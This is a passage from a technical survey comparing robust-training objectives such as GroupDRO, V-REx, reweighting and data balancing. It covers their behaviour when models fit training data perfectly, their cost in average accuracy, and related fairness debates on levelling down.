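| 0.0002, 0.0004 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0, 1 |

V-REx therefore turns into ERM with equal environment weights as the risks vanish. A larger β only delays this.

GroupDRO's exact weights do not fade in this way, but its online algorithm multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a loss. When the losses are close to zero, these factors are close to one, so the weights stop changing and GroupDRO amounts to training on data with fixed, unequal weights.

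### Training with and without regularization

Sagawa and colleagues measured the effect on real networks. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They compared three ways of training:

- Standard training used the default settings and ran until the models fitted the data almost perfectly, which took 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.
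- Strong ℓ2 training added a large penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. The penalty coefficient was 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, compared with a default of 0.0001.
- Early stopping ended training after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training | GroupDRO, training | ERM, test | GroupDRO, test |
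|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
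| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, models using either objective reach at least 99% accuracy on the worst group in training but do much worse on the same group at test. The models therefore fit rare groups but generalize poorly on them.

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that GroupDRO brings no improvement in this setting. This holds on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds GroupDRO is 17 points ahead of ERM. Judging by the standard errors they report in a later experiment, the sampling error of this gap is only about 2.5 points. Differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. GroupDRO may also lead training to a different minimizer than ERM does, even if the two objectives have the same minimizers, because it gives the rare groups more weight before the losses vanish and the network keeps some of the features it learned then.

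Regularization alone makes ERM worse. On Waterbirds, its worst-group test accuracy falls from 60.0% to 21.3% with the ℓ2 penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. A regularized model cannot fit all the training data, and with ERM the errors fall on the rare group because it contributes little to the average loss. GroupDRO keeps that group's training accuracy high, and with regularization most of that accuracy carries over to new data.

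The ℓ2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths between 0.01 and 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than the default BERT model's. Stopping early, after three epochs, did work. BERT is usually fine-tuned for about that long, so the regularization in this case was ordinary practice.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with regularization, some groups generalize worse than others. In the Waterbirds model with the strong ℓ2 penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's training risk $\hat R_g$ and minimize

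$$\max_g\Big[\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big]$$

where $C$ is a constant to tune. The added term does not depend on the parameters, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged and affects only which group counts as the worst. With $C=2$, a group of 56 images gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. For the two to tie, the smaller group's training loss must be 0.23 lower.

Combined with the strong ℓ2 penalty, this raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting the error by more than a third. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The best value on Waterbirds was $C=2$. At $C=4$, the smaller groups did better but the larger ones did worse.

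The adjustment has no effect on ERM because it only adds a constant to the average. It would affect V-REx, because unequal adjustments make the variance positive even when every training risk is zero. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Why the weights stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why unequal weights may have no lasting effect. They study every method that trains on a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change between steps. These methods include fixed reweighting, GroupDRO and CVaR.

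The simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

so it only ever adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. The weights $q_i$ change the sizes of these multiples but not the directions available. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one perfect fit is reachable from a given starting point in these directions. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must end there.

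For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 1 and 0, and all parameters start at zero. Every model that gradient descent can reach has the form $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)$. Fitting both labels requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=0$, so the result is always (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The model (1, 0, 0) also fits both examples but ignores the third feature, so it would be better if that feature were spurious. No choice of weights on the examples would lead gradient descent to it.

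This argument does not require the weights to be positive, so V-REx also ends at the same model if its training error reaches zero, although Zhai and colleagues do not discuss variance penalties.

In a test of this result, a linear model trained on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one, converged to the same parameters under ERM, fixed reweighting and GroupDRO.

When a neural network is wide enough, its weights change so little during training that a linear model approximates it well. Zhai and colleagues use this to show that, for squared error, a reweighted network and an ERM network trained from the same initial weights make predictions that differ by at most a constant times the width to the power −1/4. Making the network 16 times wider halves this bound.

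### Classification and weak regularization

With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, no finite parameters bring the training loss to zero. The parameters of a linear classifier grow without limit, while their direction settles on the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. An example's *margin* $z$ is its label, +1 or −1, times the classifier's output, and its loss is close to $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. Multiplying the loss by a weight $w$ gives

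$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 4.6. This matters a lot when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they are around 1,000. Earlier work showed that fixed weights do not affect the final direction, and Zhai and colleagues extend this result to weights that change but converge to positive values.

Weak ℓ2 regularization does not restore the effect of the weights. For squared error, if the regularized wide network still has a training risk below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A similar result holds for the logistic loss at test points that are not too close to the decision boundary. A penalty can therefore make a substantial difference only by preventing a close fit to the training data, as the strong penalties did in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

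The theory assumes a linear model or a very wide, fully connected network with a smooth activation function, trained for an unlimited time with a small learning rate. ResNet-50 meets none of the architectural conditions. Training can also take very long to approach the limit, so the theory does not contradict GroupDRO's lead on Waterbirds after 300 epochs. The theory does not cover unregularized wide networks trained with the logistic loss, because their growing parameters break the linear approximation.

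### When a perfect fit rules out invariance

These results concern only gradient descent on weighted losses. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some problems no training method can reliably find an invariant model that fits the training data perfectly.

In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the input in environment $e$ is

$$x=y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s+\text{noise}$$

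The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal and $\mu_s$, perpendicular to it, is the spurious one. The number $\theta_e$ sets the strength and sign of the spurious relation. There are two training environments, and the test environment can have any $\theta$ between −1 and 1. For a linear classifier $w$ and noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, the error rate is

$$Q\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$$

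where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, the numerator is zero or negative at some $\theta$, and the error there is at least 50%.

The proof shows that the part of $w$ outside the span of the training inputs has almost no effect on predictions, so $w$ is effectively a sum of terms $c_iy_ix_i$. With far more dimensions than examples, the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the margin on example $i$ comes mostly from its own term, and fitting that example requires a positive $c_i$. But that term also contains $\mu_c+\theta_e\mu_s$, so memorizing the example adds some of the spurious signal to the classifier.

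Suppose there are 800 examples with θ = 1 and 100 with θ = 0, all with the same coefficient, and $\mu_s$ is twice as long as $\mu_c$. The invariant alignment $w\cdot\mu_c$ is then proportional to 900, and the spurious alignment $w\cdot\mu_s$ is proportional to 800 × 4 = 3,200. At θ = −1, this classifier is wrong more often than right.

A classifier that does not have to fit all its training data can cancel the spurious signal. If the environments have θ = 1 and θ = 0.5, averaging $yx$ in each gives about $\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $\mu_c+\tfrac12\mu_s$. Twice the second average minus the first leaves $\mu_c$. This subtraction gives examples from the first environment negative coefficients, and MM-REx uses the same kind of negative weighting. The classifier therefore tends to misclassify those examples and cannot fit the training data perfectly.

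Wald and colleagues prove that there are problems in which all three of the following hold, each with at least 99% probability:

- A two-stage method finds a classifier whose worst-case error over θ is below any chosen level.
- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, fits all the training data.
- Every method that fits all the training data with at least a given margin has a worst-case error of 50% or more.

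In these problems, the classifier $\mu_c$ can be both invariant and a perfect fit, but the training data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other perfect fits.

The theorem covers linear classifiers and normally distributed noise, and Wald and colleagues choose the signal strengths and the dimension so that it holds. The first environment has θ = 1, and the spurious relation in the second must not be too strongly reversed. If the environments are equally large, the second's θ must be above about −0.01, even at the largest margin the theorem allows. If it were −1, memorizing equal numbers of examples from each environment would cancel the spurious signal. This limit on θ disappears if the second environment is small enough relative to the first.

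In simulations with few dimensions, V-REx, GroupDRO and several other methods had much lower worst-case errors than ERM. Beyond a few hundred dimensions, they all fitted the training data perfectly and gradually became as bad as ERM. A two-stage method, which trains one classifier for each of the two environments and then combines them using a V-REx penalty, remained robust. The second stage could not memorize the data because it had only two combination weights to learn.

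### Losses that keep the weights effective

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the weights lose their effect because the usual losses have exponential tails. They propose a loss that, beyond some threshold, falls as a power of the margin $z$, such as $1/z^\alpha$. With α = 1, the gradient for an example with weight $w$ is proportional to $w/z^2$, so an example with weight 100 has the same gradient as an example with weight 1 when its margin is 10 times as large. This ratio of margins does not shrink as the margins grow, so the weights still affect the classifier that training converges to, even when the model fits every training example.

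One analysis covers a linear problem in which one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, but the classes are equally common at test time. With α = 1, weighting the rare class by about $\tau^3$ gives a test error that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, if the signal is strong enough. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting.

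The cube is surprising because standard importance weighting would use τ, but a rough calculation explains it. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the margin on each example is proportional to its coefficient $c_i$, and the squared length of $w$ is proportional to the sum of the $c_i^2$. Minimizing the sum of $w_i/c_i$ for a fixed length, where $w_i$ is the example's weight, makes $c_i$ proportional to the cube root of $w_i$. The rare class needs coefficients τ times as large to balance the common one, so its weight has to be $\tau^3$, or 1,000 for τ = 10.

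The reweighted loss outperformed reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points in experiments with neural networks on two image datasets, CelebA and an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10.

The result of Wald and colleagues still applies here, because it covers every loss that leads to a perfect fit with a sufficient margin. Reweighting helps when some positive combination of the examples gives a good classifier, as it does for unbalanced classes. In the two-environment example with θ = 1 and θ = 0.5, and with $\mu_s$ twice as long as $\mu_c$, every memorized example adds at least twice as much spurious alignment as invariant alignment, so no positive weights can correct the problem.

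Zhai and colleagues also mention the option of changing the classifier's outputs during training so that small groups get larger margins. Only multiplying the outputs has a lasting effect. Adding a constant to them is equivalent to reweighting an exponential loss, so its effect fades as that of reweighting does.

### Memorizing wrong labels

Wrong labels make the problem worse because a model can only fit them by memorizing them. *Understanding Domain Generalization* analyses this for ERM with linear classifiers, where the implicit bias favours the perfect fit with the smallest parameters. Every memorized example makes the parameters larger. Suppose a stable feature always gives the true label, a spurious feature agrees with it 99% of the time, and there are 1,000 training examples. The number of examples each type of classifier has to memorize is then:

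| Wrong labels | Using the stable feature | Using the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

Noise shrinks the advantage of the stable feature. If the spurious feature is also simpler, so that using it takes smaller parameters, ERM can produce a model that relies on it instead. In simulations, label noise raised the error on the minority groups much more than on the majority, and more training data reduced the minority groups' error.

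The researchers then trained small convolutional networks on Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise. ERM was competitive when there was almost no noise. As the noise increased, IRM and V-REx did much better than ERM, with GroupDRO slightly behind them. When the researchers extended training from 5,000 to 20,000 steps with 25% of the labels wrong, ERM and GroupDRO memorized the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties largely did not.

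A perfect fit minimizes both objectives, but they affect memorization differently during training. GroupDRO slows memorization at first by concentrating on the worst environment, but lower losses always improve its objective. V-REx can undo memorization through the negative weights described earlier. With two environments and β = 100, the easier one gets a negative weight as soon as the risks differ by more than 0.01. A strong variance penalty can therefore act as regularization, but it does not guarantee that the model will avoid a perfect fit. V-REx still reached one in the high-dimensional simulations of Wald and colleagues, probably because memorizing all the examples at once was easy there.

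IRM has a related effect. With a penalty weight of 100, the penalty for a single example reverses the gradient while the predicted probability of the given label is between about 50% and 78%. This makes it hard for a network to start memorizing that example. The actual penalty uses averages over an environment, so this single-example calculation is only an approximation.

The advantage on Colored MNIST did not carry over to photographs. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for pretrained ResNet-50 networks, first without added noise and then with 10% of the labels wrong. In the first two rows, each group is its own environment. The last two rows use only two environments, and the second environment has twice as many minority examples as the first.

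| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, four environments | 86.7 / 61.4 | 84.9 / 61.9 | 87.0 / 58.8 | 87.4 / 59.2 |
| CelebA, four environments | 88.1 / 63.1 | 87.6 / 63.0 | 88.0 / 59.3 | 89.3 / 60.2 |
| Waterbirds, two environments | 81.5 / 64.6 | 82.6 / 65.6 | 78.5 / 63.3 | 78.3 / 66.6 |
| CelebA, two environments | 71.7 / 65.4 | 71.9 / 61.7 | 75.4 / 62.4 | 73.9 / 69.9 |

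No method is consistently best. ERM does far better here than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, partly because it weights every environment equally, which means weighting every group equally when there are four environments. GroupDRO does worse than in those experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that their search for good settings may have been too narrow.

Pretrained networks may need fewer training steps and so have less time to memorize noise. The two-environment datasets also give V-REx little variation to use, because the strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than 2 percentage points between the environments, compared with 10 on Colored MNIST.

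### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned to recognize their shape. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed keeping such a network's features and retraining only its last layer, a linear classifier, on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Such data can come from a held-out set with the same number of examples from each group.

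Held-out data matter because the network has already fitted its training examples. Its group losses on them are close to zero, so reweighting them has little effect. On held-out examples, the errors in the rare groups show up again. Retraining a single layer also makes GroupDRO easier to analyse, because the problem is convex with cross-entropy loss and the online algorithm's convergence guarantee applies. V-REx does not gain this advantage, because the variance of the risks may still be non-convex.

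The last layer can still overfit, however. In one experiment on Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features derived from a fixed, pretrained network, with a penalty for unequal false negative rates between backgrounds. The penalty reduced the difference as long as the classifier could not fit all the training data. With about 1,000 features or more, the classifier fitted all the data and the penalty stopped working. With their two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

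The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 input features, and many balanced held-out sets have fewer examples than that. Holding out half of the Waterbirds training set would provide about 28 images of waterbirds on land for retraining, so a set balanced across the four groups would have about 112 images. A classifier with 2,048 weights can usually fit 112 images perfectly, so it would still need an ℓ2 penalty, early stopping or fewer features. Last-layer retraining therefore reduces the number of parameters to regularize, but it removes the need for regularization only if there are enough held-out examples.

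Better pretraining can help even where reweighting cannot, because it gives training a better starting point. Zhai and colleagues point out that the model reached by reweighting depends on the training examples and the starting parameters, even when it does not depend on how the examples are weighted.

Zhai's 2025 thesis on pretrained models studies the common practice of fitting a linear classifier to the features of a fixed network. A classifier with too few features cannot represent the right answer, but adding features makes it harder to estimate from limited data. The results on linear models apply directly to such a classifier, without assuming a very wide network. If the classifier has more features than training examples and fits every example, the weights again have no lasting effect under the usual losses, however good the pretrained features are.

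## What each objective costs in average performance

ERM minimizes average training loss by definition, so an objective that selects a different predictor can at best match it on that measure. Average performance can drop for three reasons, which don't affect GroupDRO and V-REx equally.

A *capacity cost* arises when a model cannot fit all groups at once. In the earlier toy problem, the model gives the same answer θ to a large and a small group. Moving from ERM's θ = 0.1 to GroupDRO's θ = 0.5 lowers the small group's loss by 0.56 and raises the large group's by 0.24. Because the large group has nine times as many examples, the average loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25. V-REx also selects θ = 0.5 here, for any β. A more flexible model with a separate answer for each group would have zero loss on both, so neither objective would raise the average loss.

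A model loses average performance in training when it gives up a feature that predicts the label well there but may not do so later. GroupDRO gives up such a feature only if it predicts poorly in some training group or environment. V-REx can give up a feature even when it helps in every environment, because the V-REx objective is not monotone. On Colored MNIST, V-REx lost about 15 points of training accuracy.

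A *levelling cost* arises when a model gets worse on an easy environment only to match a hard one. Suppose two clinics photograph skin lesions, and the lowest possible error rates are 5% at the clinic with the better camera and 20% at the other. Adding random mistakes at the first clinic lowers the V-REx objective until the gap between the two error rates shrinks to 1/β. At β = 100, the first clinic's error rate rises to 19% while the second's stays at 20%. If β is below about 6.7, adding mistakes does not lower the objective.

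GroupDRO never rewards the extra mistakes, but it penalizes them only once the first clinic has the highest risk. Adding the average risk to the objective, with a small weight, penalizes them in every case.

| Cost | GroupDRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes, if it lowers the largest risk | Yes, more so as β grows |
| Feature | Only if the feature does badly in some training group or environment | Yes, even if the feature helps in all of them |
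| Levelling | No reward, but possible through ties | Yes, if β is large enough |

### The measured cost of GroupDRO

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting (their equal-sampling baseline) and GroupDRO with the same range of ℓ2 penalties. They stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
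|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Compared with ERM, GroupDRO loses between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy and gains between 11 and 41 points on the worst group. On CelebA and MultiNLI, its adaptive weights do not lower average accuracy relative to upweighting. On Waterbirds, they lower it by 1.6 points and raise worst-group accuracy by 3.4. Upweighting does worse than ERM on both measures on MultiNLI.

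The price of worst-group accuracy can also rise steeply. Other experiments by Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds give this sequence:

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| GroupDRO, standard settings | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| GroupDRO, strong ℓ2 penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| GroupDRO, strong ℓ2 penalty and group-size adjustment | 93.7 | 90.5 |

The first 17 points of improvement in worst-group accuracy did not reduce average accuracy. The next 8 reduced it by less than one point, and the last 6 by almost three. The last drop is probably due to limited model capacity, because the group-size adjustment changes only which groups the training favours, and the strongly regularized model can no longer fit them all. On CelebA, the adjustment produced a smaller worst-group gain of 1.1 points and reduced average accuracy by only 0.1.

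### Which mixture the average describes

Because the Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Landbirds on land count for 73.0%, waterbirds on water 22.0%, landbirds on water 3.8% and waterbirds on land 1.2%. A one-point drop in accuracy on landbirds on land therefore lowers the average by 0.73 points, while the same drop on waterbirds on land lowers it by 0.012 points.

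This average is the right measure of cost if future data have the same mixture of groups. If they do not, it can have the wrong sign. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the smallest group, $r$ the accuracy on all the others together, and $p$ the smallest group's share of the test data. The average is then

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

The reported averages determine $r$ for each method, if the lowest accuracy is the one on the smallest group. ERM and GroupDRO then have equal averages at the following values of $p$, provided that the other groups keep their relative proportions:

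| Dataset | Smallest group's share in training | Share at which the averages are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | about 12% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | about 5% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | about 12% |

Above these shares, GroupDRO has both higher average accuracy and higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. For example, if waterbirds on land made up a quarter of the test images, average accuracy would be about 89% for ERM and 93% for GroupDRO.

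The same holds when a model gives up a feature. Ignoring colour on Colored MNIST lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on the training mixture but raises it by 65 points in the test environment.

### Balancing the data instead

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether GroupDRO is needed. They balanced the groups either by sampling each one equally often or by discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not.

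They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, and selected the best by worst-group validation accuracy. The worst-group test accuracies were:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

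Except on MultiNLI, the differences between the last three methods are not statistically significant. Discarding took a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for GroupDRO. It also depended far less on regularization. When only weak regularization was allowed, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for GroupDRO.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its spurious correlation is mild. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing the groups removes the correlation completely, but doing so by discarding examples loses more than 95% of the data. GroupDRO, by contrast, can adjust the group weights by only as much as the losses require.

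ERM does far better in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues than in the earlier one by Sagawa and colleagues, with 85.5% instead of 63.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Idrissi and colleagues searched more hyperparameter settings, including batches of as few as two examples, so part of GroupDRO's apparent advantage in the earlier comparison may have come from a narrower search for ERM.

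All these methods still need group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for GroupDRO and by 10.4 for discarding.

### Harder datasets

Idrissi and colleagues do not give the average accuracy within each dataset, so their results do not settle whether balancing also costs less in that respect. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, report both measures, in a benchmark that they later revised. They tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy and weighted the averages by the training proportions. Each cell gives the average followed by the worst-group accuracy:

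| Dataset | Groups | ERM | Group balancing | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 97.8 / 80.1 | 95.5 / 88.1 | 94.3 / 85.7 |
| CelebA | 4 | 83.4 / 78.7 | 91.1 / 88.6 | 91.4 / 89.4 |
| UrbanCars | 8 | 96.4 / 56.8 | 92.8 / 82.7 | 92.7 / 78.9 |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 96.0 / 29.3 | 79.1 / 69.9 | 78.2 / 65.5 |

Balancing lowers average accuracy about as much as GroupDRO does, or slightly less. Joshi and colleagues state that balancing also has higher worst-group accuracy than GroupDRO on every dataset, but in their CelebA results GroupDRO is 0.8 points ahead.

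On CelebA, both methods appear to raise average accuracy by about 8 points because the ERM model they are compared with was tuned for the worst group and averaged only 83.4%. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues averaged 94.9%, and GroupDRO's 91.4% is 3.5 points lower.

The drop in average performance is by far the largest on SpuCoSun, at almost 18 points for GroupDRO. Its images show four types of scene, each with an added object such as a ball or a bagel. In training, the object matches the scene in 98.5% of the images, and the twelve groups where it does not match share the other 1.5%. The drop probably comes mostly from which features the model relies on, because the object alone almost determines the label in training and the scenes are harder to recognize.

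The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over methods, grew from at most 5 points with four groups to about 18 with sixteen, though Joshi and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in other ways. The number of groups alone does not determine the loss in average accuracy. On SpuCoAnimals, which has eight groups in four classes, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 39.0% to 67.1% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

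None of these comparisons includes V-REx. The evidence that it loses average performance by evening out risk across environments therefore comes from the algebra and small constructed examples, not from measurements on photographs or text.

### Precision and other measures

Worst-case precision can fall as well as average accuracy. A model's precision for a class is the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and its worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on a test set with equally large groups, but lower worst-case precision.

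A made-up screening test shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill:

| Model | Ill patients found | False alarms | Accuracy, ill | Accuracy, healthy | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 10 | 60% | 98.9% | 75% | 97% |
| Sensitive | 45 | 95 | 90% | 90% | 32% | 90% |

The sensitive model performs much better on the worse-served class, so GroupDRO would select it if the groups were ill and healthy patients. But two-thirds of the model's alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm, since a second scan does less harm than unnecessary surgery.

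Yang and colleagues call the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision fundamental, and report that many other measures also fall as worst-group accuracy rises. Their evidence is a correlation across models trained on representative datasets, which does not prove that improving worst-group accuracy must reduce precision. A model with better features could improve both. Still, the correlation is a good reason to report precision alongside worst-group accuracy, particularly in medicine.

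On six datasets, selecting models by overall accuracy, without group labels, led to a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best available choice. Selecting by accuracy on the worst *class*, which also requires no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

### Equal risk as a goal

Fairness research can treat equal risk as a goal in itself. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, define a model as fair if the groups' average losses differ little. According to *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), which restates their definition, fairness is perfect when all groups have the same risk.

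Yet the objective that Williamson and Menon propose is based on CVaR, which does not reward making groups more equal by raising the lower risks. In the earlier example with risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.35, the sum of the mean risk (0.25) and the deviation of the risks (0.10). Raising the lowest risk from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the deviation to 0.075 but raises the mean to 0.275, so the CVaR is still 0.35.

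*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) continues this approach with *coherent* risk measures, a class that includes CVaR and requires monotonicity. Another member is the mean plus $c$ times the upper semideviation, the average amount by which risks exceed the mean:

$$\bar R+\frac{c}{m}\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)_+$$

For $c$ between 0 and 1, raising a below-average risk always increases the mean by at least as much as it reduces the penalty. An objective with a weak enough penalty can therefore discourage unequal risks without rewarding increases in below-average risks.

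### The criticism of levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods achieve equality by making some people worse off without making anyone better off. They call this *levelling down*, a term from political philosophy.

One example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Designers can label more of the uncertain Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point, labelling more of them as high risk would reduce accuracy too much. A method that requires equal *recall*, the share of actual cases that the system finds, then closes the remaining gap by labelling some white patients as low risk. This misses more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients.

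Maximizing accuracy under an equality constraint encourages lowering the better-served group's performance. Suppose recall is 90% in one group and 70% in the other, and changing a group's recall by $x$ points reduces accuracy by $x^2$ units, because a method can change the least certain predictions first. Raising the lower group by 20 points reduces accuracy by 400 units. Moving both groups by 10 points reduces it by only 200, so the constrained optimum is 80% recall in both groups. The better-served group loses 10 points, and the other group gains 10 instead of 20.

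Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on data about income and credit. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-served group did worse. Reporting only this gap hides who gained and who lost. They acknowledge that these tests do not show whether the losses were avoidable. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in recall while lowering average recall for every group.

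The disagreement is about whether equality has value in itself. A strict egalitarian can accept levelling down because it removes an inequality. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, some researchers defend this position for machine learning by arguing that nobody can justify distributing prediction errors unequally. But most egalitarians also value welfare, and can reject equality that helps no one. The objection to levelling down seems strongest for medical diagnosis, where missing one patient's cancer does not make another patient's easier to find. It is weaker for scarce goods such as jobs, where one group's loss can be another's gain.

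The criticism concerns constraints on recall and selection rates, but it applies equally to a variance penalty on the clinics' error rates. It is not automatically an objection to V-REx as a way to find stable features. On Colored MNIST, switching from colour to shape is levelling down if judged by the training risks alone, and the benefit appears only at test, when the colours are reversed.

### Minimum standards and minimax fairness

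Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints* instead, which require a certain level of performance in every group. With a minimum recall of 85%, the group at 70% would rise to 85% and the group at 90% would stay at 90%. The groups can still differ, and none has to get worse just to match another.

*Minimax fairness* applies the GroupDRO objective to demographic groups. The objective resembles the maximin principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Unlike a minimum standard, it sets no level of performance that counts as good enough for the worst group, so a tiny gain for that group can justify a large loss for everyone else. It doesn't reward making other groups worse off when the worst group gains nothing, but it places no limit on how much they can lose when the model's limited capacity is shifted towards the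 worst group.

Average performance can suffer severely when the groups are unknown and may be very small. According to *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024), Martínez and colleagues showed in 2020 that protecting every sufficiently small group can lead to a *uniform classifier*, which gives each label the same probability for every input. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, a 90% forecast has a loss of 2.30 when it is wrong, while a 50% forecast always has a loss of 0.69. If any example might belong to the worst group and either label is possible, forecasting 50% every time minimizes the worst possible loss, but the predictions then ignore the input.

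## What direct comparisons on benchmarks show

The DomainBed suite, from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), tests image classifiers in an environment they did not see in training. It trains them on all but one environment of a dataset, measures their accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment. Two of the seven datasets are variants of MNIST, one coloured and one rotated, and the other five consist of photographs and artwork. PACS, for example, shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

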